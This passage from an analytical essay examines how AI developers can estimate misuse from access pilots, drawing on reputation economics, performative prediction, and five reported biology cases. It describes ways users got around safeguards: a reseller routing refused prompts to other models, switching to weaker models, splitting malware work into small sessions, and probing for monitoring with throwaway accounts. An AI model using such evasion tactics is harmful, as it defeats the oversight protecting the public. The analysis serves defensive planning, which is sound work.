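Economists have long studied this behavior. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models someone who has to decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can show reliability, so that person benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate information or doing useful work, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the typical outcome in such models as a period of building trust, followed by exploitation that destroys it. In their own model, a spy who may have secret information avoids using it for a while, so that the target will think the spy knows nothing and act more openly.

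Sobel's argument applies when good behavior earns a particular user more access. An attacker might spend six months doing honest malware analysis in the lowest tier of a trusted-tester program because a clean record would help them get into the next tier. The argument applies less well to the invented pilot, since general release gives everyone access, whether or not they took part. A lone attacker gains almost nothing by keeping the pilot's figures low, because one more case would raise the estimate by only 20 accounts, so their only reason to wait would be to avoid the heavier monitoring.

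An organized group is more like the spy, because it would have a reason to behave well until release. If it controlled 100 of the 32,000 accounts and the developer hadn't linked them, about five would be in the pilot. The pilot found four misusers and could have passed with up to eight, so it would have failed if those five had been caught misusing the model too.

Research on lending suggests that a record built under supervision can help predict how someone will behave without it. In the model in *Monitoring and Reputation* (1991), new borrowers build a record while a bank monitors their loans, and some may later borrow directly from investors without that monitoring. A borrower who defaults risks losing that record. A vetted security firm has a similar reason to behave well after a pilot, but an anonymous user who can open another account in a minute does not.

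Watson (1999), *Starting small and renegotiation*, studies two partners who are unsure of each other's intentions. Together they set the stakes of their relationship, and each decides whether to cooperate or betray. Watson's companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, examines the most efficient outcomes and finds that stakes generally start low and grow. Trustworthy and untrustworthy partners separate quickly, and two trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first. The separation is quick only in these most efficient outcomes, unlike in the 1999 paper, which holds the partners to a strict condition on renegotiating their arrangement.

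The idea is to make an untrustworthy partner betray early, while little is at stake, which works only if the stakes rise slowly. If monitoring stays the same, an attacker with a monthly discount factor of 0.95 gains by waiting another month whenever next month's prize is more than about 5.3% larger than this month's. Raising the stakes tenfold without giving that attacker a reason to wait would take 45 months. A more patient attacker would require a slower increase.

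AI developers usually raise the stakes in much larger jumps. The step from explaining a famous virus to helping with exploit development is far more than 5.3%, so an attacker may wait through a pilot on the easy topic to reach the hard one. Unlike in Watson's setting, the developer in an AI pilot doubts the user much more than the user doubts the developer, and Watson notes that one-sided uncertainty leads to qualitatively different results. Separation also requires that the other partner notice a betrayal, but an AI developer may never hear of an attack. Starting small therefore suits tiers for named organizations better than access for anonymous users.

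### Rules that change the behavior they measure

Waiting is one example of a wider problem, in which acting on a prediction changes the population it describes. Such predictions are called "performative". For example, loan applicants may rearrange their finances to suit a bank's scoring model. One common response is to keep retraining the model on the latest data until it stops changing. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this can fail badly when the decision-maker sees outcomes only for the people it accepts.

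In their simplest example, put in lending terms, nine applicants in ten have one trait, the tenth has another, and all of them would repay. The lender starts with some preference for the rarer trait, lends only to people who have it, and sees them all repay. Retraining then makes the lender as confident as the model allows that the rare trait predicts repayment. No applicant has changed their behavior, so the error comes entirely from the missing outcomes of the applicants who were refused.

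The method that Valdrighi and colleagues propose assumes the worst about the people whose outcomes are missing, within limits. To set the limits, it assumes that

difference in chance ≤ a × difference between people + b × difference between rules

The left-hand side compares the chance of some outcome in two cases. The constant a limits how much that chance can vary between similar people, and b limits how much the same kind of person can change when the rule changes.

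In the malware pilot, random selection addresses the first term because it makes the admitted accounts similar to the refused ones. Adversaries who wait affect the second term, because they behave differently after release even though their accounts look the same. If the developer assumed that release could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the pilot's misuse rate of 0.25%, the rate would be at most 0.75%, or 240 accounts. But the pilot provides no evidence for choosing 0.5 percentage points rather than 2.

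Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that if a fixed threshold decides whom to accept, neither a nor b can be estimated from the accepted cases alone. In one experiment, they estimate a from a small set of applicants accepted at random, much as a pilot would. Estimating b requires comparing behavior under two rules, so the developer has to put a second rule into effect. A phased rollout does this, but misusers who wait until the last step won't show up in the earlier ones.

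In a simulated lending market, the method placed rejected applicants' chance of repaying between about 16% and 24% on average. Setting the parameter *a* 50% too high or too low barely changed the model's overall performance. These results are encouraging for lenders, but the main experiments assume that a given kind of borrower is equally likely to repay whatever the lending rule is. That assumption is false for adversaries who wait until the pilot is over.

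### Five biology cases and displacement

Attackers who move to another model leave no trace in a pilot, so evidence of where they go is rare. Anthropic's September report offers some evidence in five cases of biology research that could support weapons development. In each case, the people involved bypassed controls meant to block access to Claude from unsupported regions.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but they planned to work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a reseller platform that served dozens of life scientists. The platform's developers, not the researchers, had built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's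 model. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned and began sending biology prompts to more permissive models. A test of the new system failed if any prompts that Claude normally rejects reached Claude.

That test points to a problem with estimating misuse from a refusal log. If a reseller diverts suspicious requests before they arrive, the log will record less misuse even though demand for it hasn't changed.

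In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models, because the company's classifiers block such work on its stronger ones. Anthropic judges that the help was limited and mainly clerical. The safeguards moved the user to weaker models, but Anthropic also ran those and could still see what the user was doing.

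The other three cases met less resistance. One user, working through a reseller with more than a dozen customers, had Claude Opus 5 draft a full grant application in about an hour on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the research was dual-use and explicitly aimed at weakening the virus. The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes, and one asked Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports. Anthropic had designed its classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, so the classifier mostly did not block this work.

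Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Andrew Weber, an outside expert from the Council on Strategic Risks who reviewed the report before publication, went further, calling the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The published details support Anthropic's more cautious wording. In a separate sweep of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A reviewer would find it difficult to mark each of the five cases as misuse or not, and a misuse rate for this group would depend mainly on how misuse is defined.

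Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities is through programs for trusted users. The cases give this some support. A check on the institution might have revealed the military connection in the first case, and the platform had used a service with zero data retention to hide its content. But vetting can't reveal a purpose the applicant doesn't know. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, where most of the thousands of staff believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so many of them could have answered a questionnaire about their aims honestly and passed.

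Vetting also sends some of the people it excludes elsewhere, so a low misuse rate among trusted users doesn't mean the others have stopped. Something similar happened when employees of the Chinese company Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity to train their own models. According to Anthropic, they gave up on Fable because its safeguards got in the way, then switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because they thought both had weaker safeguards.

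If a refused attacker can switch to another model and get 70% as much help, the refusal withholds only the remaining 30%, so counting attackers overstates the harm added by lifting it. But attackers who have already switched are missing from the pilot, and they have a reason to return if the assistant that lifts its refusal is better than the one they use now. If 100 of them returned to the malware assistant, it would have 180 misusers instead of the 80 estimated from the pilot.

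The report can't show how common any of this is, because it covers only selected notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The only case involving Fable or Mythos was an attempt to copy a model. Attackers may have avoided those models because of their safeguards, but Fable was available for only part of the period.

### Countermeasures and their limits

Hiding the pilot's end date does little on its own to stop attackers from waiting, because they only have to notice when general access arrives. If the pilot in the original example had a one-in-six chance of ending each month, and so lasted six months on average, waiting would be worth about 68, slightly more than the 66 with a known date. The value is higher because the attacker gains more from a possible early release than they lose from a possible late one.

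Hiding the end date of heavy monitoring works better. If the developer announces general access but keeps the pilot's monitoring in place for an unstated time, the attacker has to guess when it is safe to act. In the example, the attacker no longer gains by waiting if they believe there is at least a 71% chance that the heavy monitoring is still on. However, an attacker could test for the monitoring by using a throwaway account and seeing whether the developer reacts.

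Monitoring accounts as closely after release as during the pilot is a more direct way to remove the reason to wait, but it takes much more reviewer time. If reviewers need 15 minutes to read an account's history, the pilot's 1,600 accounts take 400 hours a month. All 32,000 would take 8,000 hours, which is about 53 full-time reviewers. Automated monitoring needs less reviewer time, but attackers have time to learn its weaknesses, so an unchanged system may stop fewer of them each month. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller sessions. Equal monitoring may also fail to deter attackers if wider access makes a successful attack more valuable, as in the table's example with a prize of 150.

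Red teams can stand in for attackers who are waiting for the pilot to end. The developer gives testers ordinary-looking accounts, asks them to misuse the answers against isolated computers, and doesn't tell its reviewers which accounts belong to testers. If the reviewers catch 12 of 20 testers, their detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 81%. At that rate, the pilot's upper bound would be slightly over the limit. The developer can repeat the exercise after release to check whether monitoring has got worse.

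But a red team can't show how many real attackers are waiting, and paid testers may be less persistent or inventive than the people they imitate. The bird flu researcher kept going for weeks, and outsiders found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch. The developer should therefore treat the testers' results as an optimistic estimate of how well it would catch a determined attacker.

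Continuing the random audits can estimate misuse by people who waited for the pilot to end. Each month after release, reviewers read the full histories of 1,600 randomly chosen accounts, as they did in the pilot. If misuse has risen from 0.25% to 1%, they should find about 16 cases instead of four. The sample has to include new accounts, or the audit will miss attackers who joined after release.

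Audits on this scale are a weak deterrent. If audited accounts face the pilot's 60% chance of being stopped and the rest face 10%, auditing 5% of accounts raises the average chance only to 12.5%, and waiting is still worth about 64. The developer would have to audit about 71% of accounts, or nearly 23,000 a month, to make waiting unattractive. Audits also find misuse only after the model has answered.

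### How much hidden misuse the limit can absorb

The developer can calculate how many waiting attackers would change its decision, even though it can't count them before release. True misuse could be up to four times the pilot's estimate of 80 accounts without exceeding the limit of 320, but only about 1.6 times the estimate's upper bound of 205.

If the estimate of 80 is right for those who acted, these multipliers mean that up to 75% of all misusers could have been waiting without breaking the limit. If the upper bound is right, the maximum is only 36%. Whether either share is plausible depends on the kind of attacker. An organized criminal group might plan six months ahead, but few teenagers looking for a virus to impress their friends will.

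Waiting also has to share this margin with the other sources of error:

true misusers = pilot estimate / (share caught × share who didn't wait) + newcomers

Suppose the reviewers catch 80% of misuse, half of all misusers wait and 100 more arrive after release. The estimate of 80 becomes 80 / (0.8 × 0.5) + 100 = 300, just under the limit. With the upper bound of 205 and the same detection rate, the total would stay within the limit only if at most 20% of misusers waited and no new ones arrived.

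Even a pilot with no misuse would leave a limited margin for undercounting. By the rule of three, the upper bound from 1,600 clean accounts is 60 misusers among the 32,000, which allows for a little over a fivefold undercount. The developer would need 3,000 clean accounts to allow for a tenfold undercount.

After release, the developer can start replacing these assumptions with counts. In the invented rollout, misuse was still 0.25% of accounts in the fifth month, when everyone had access, so there was no sign of a surge. But some attackers may have been waiting for the reviewers to leave, so the developer could keep auditing 1,600 accounts a month and apply the pilot's stopping rule, bringing back the refusal if any month's audit finds 25 cases.
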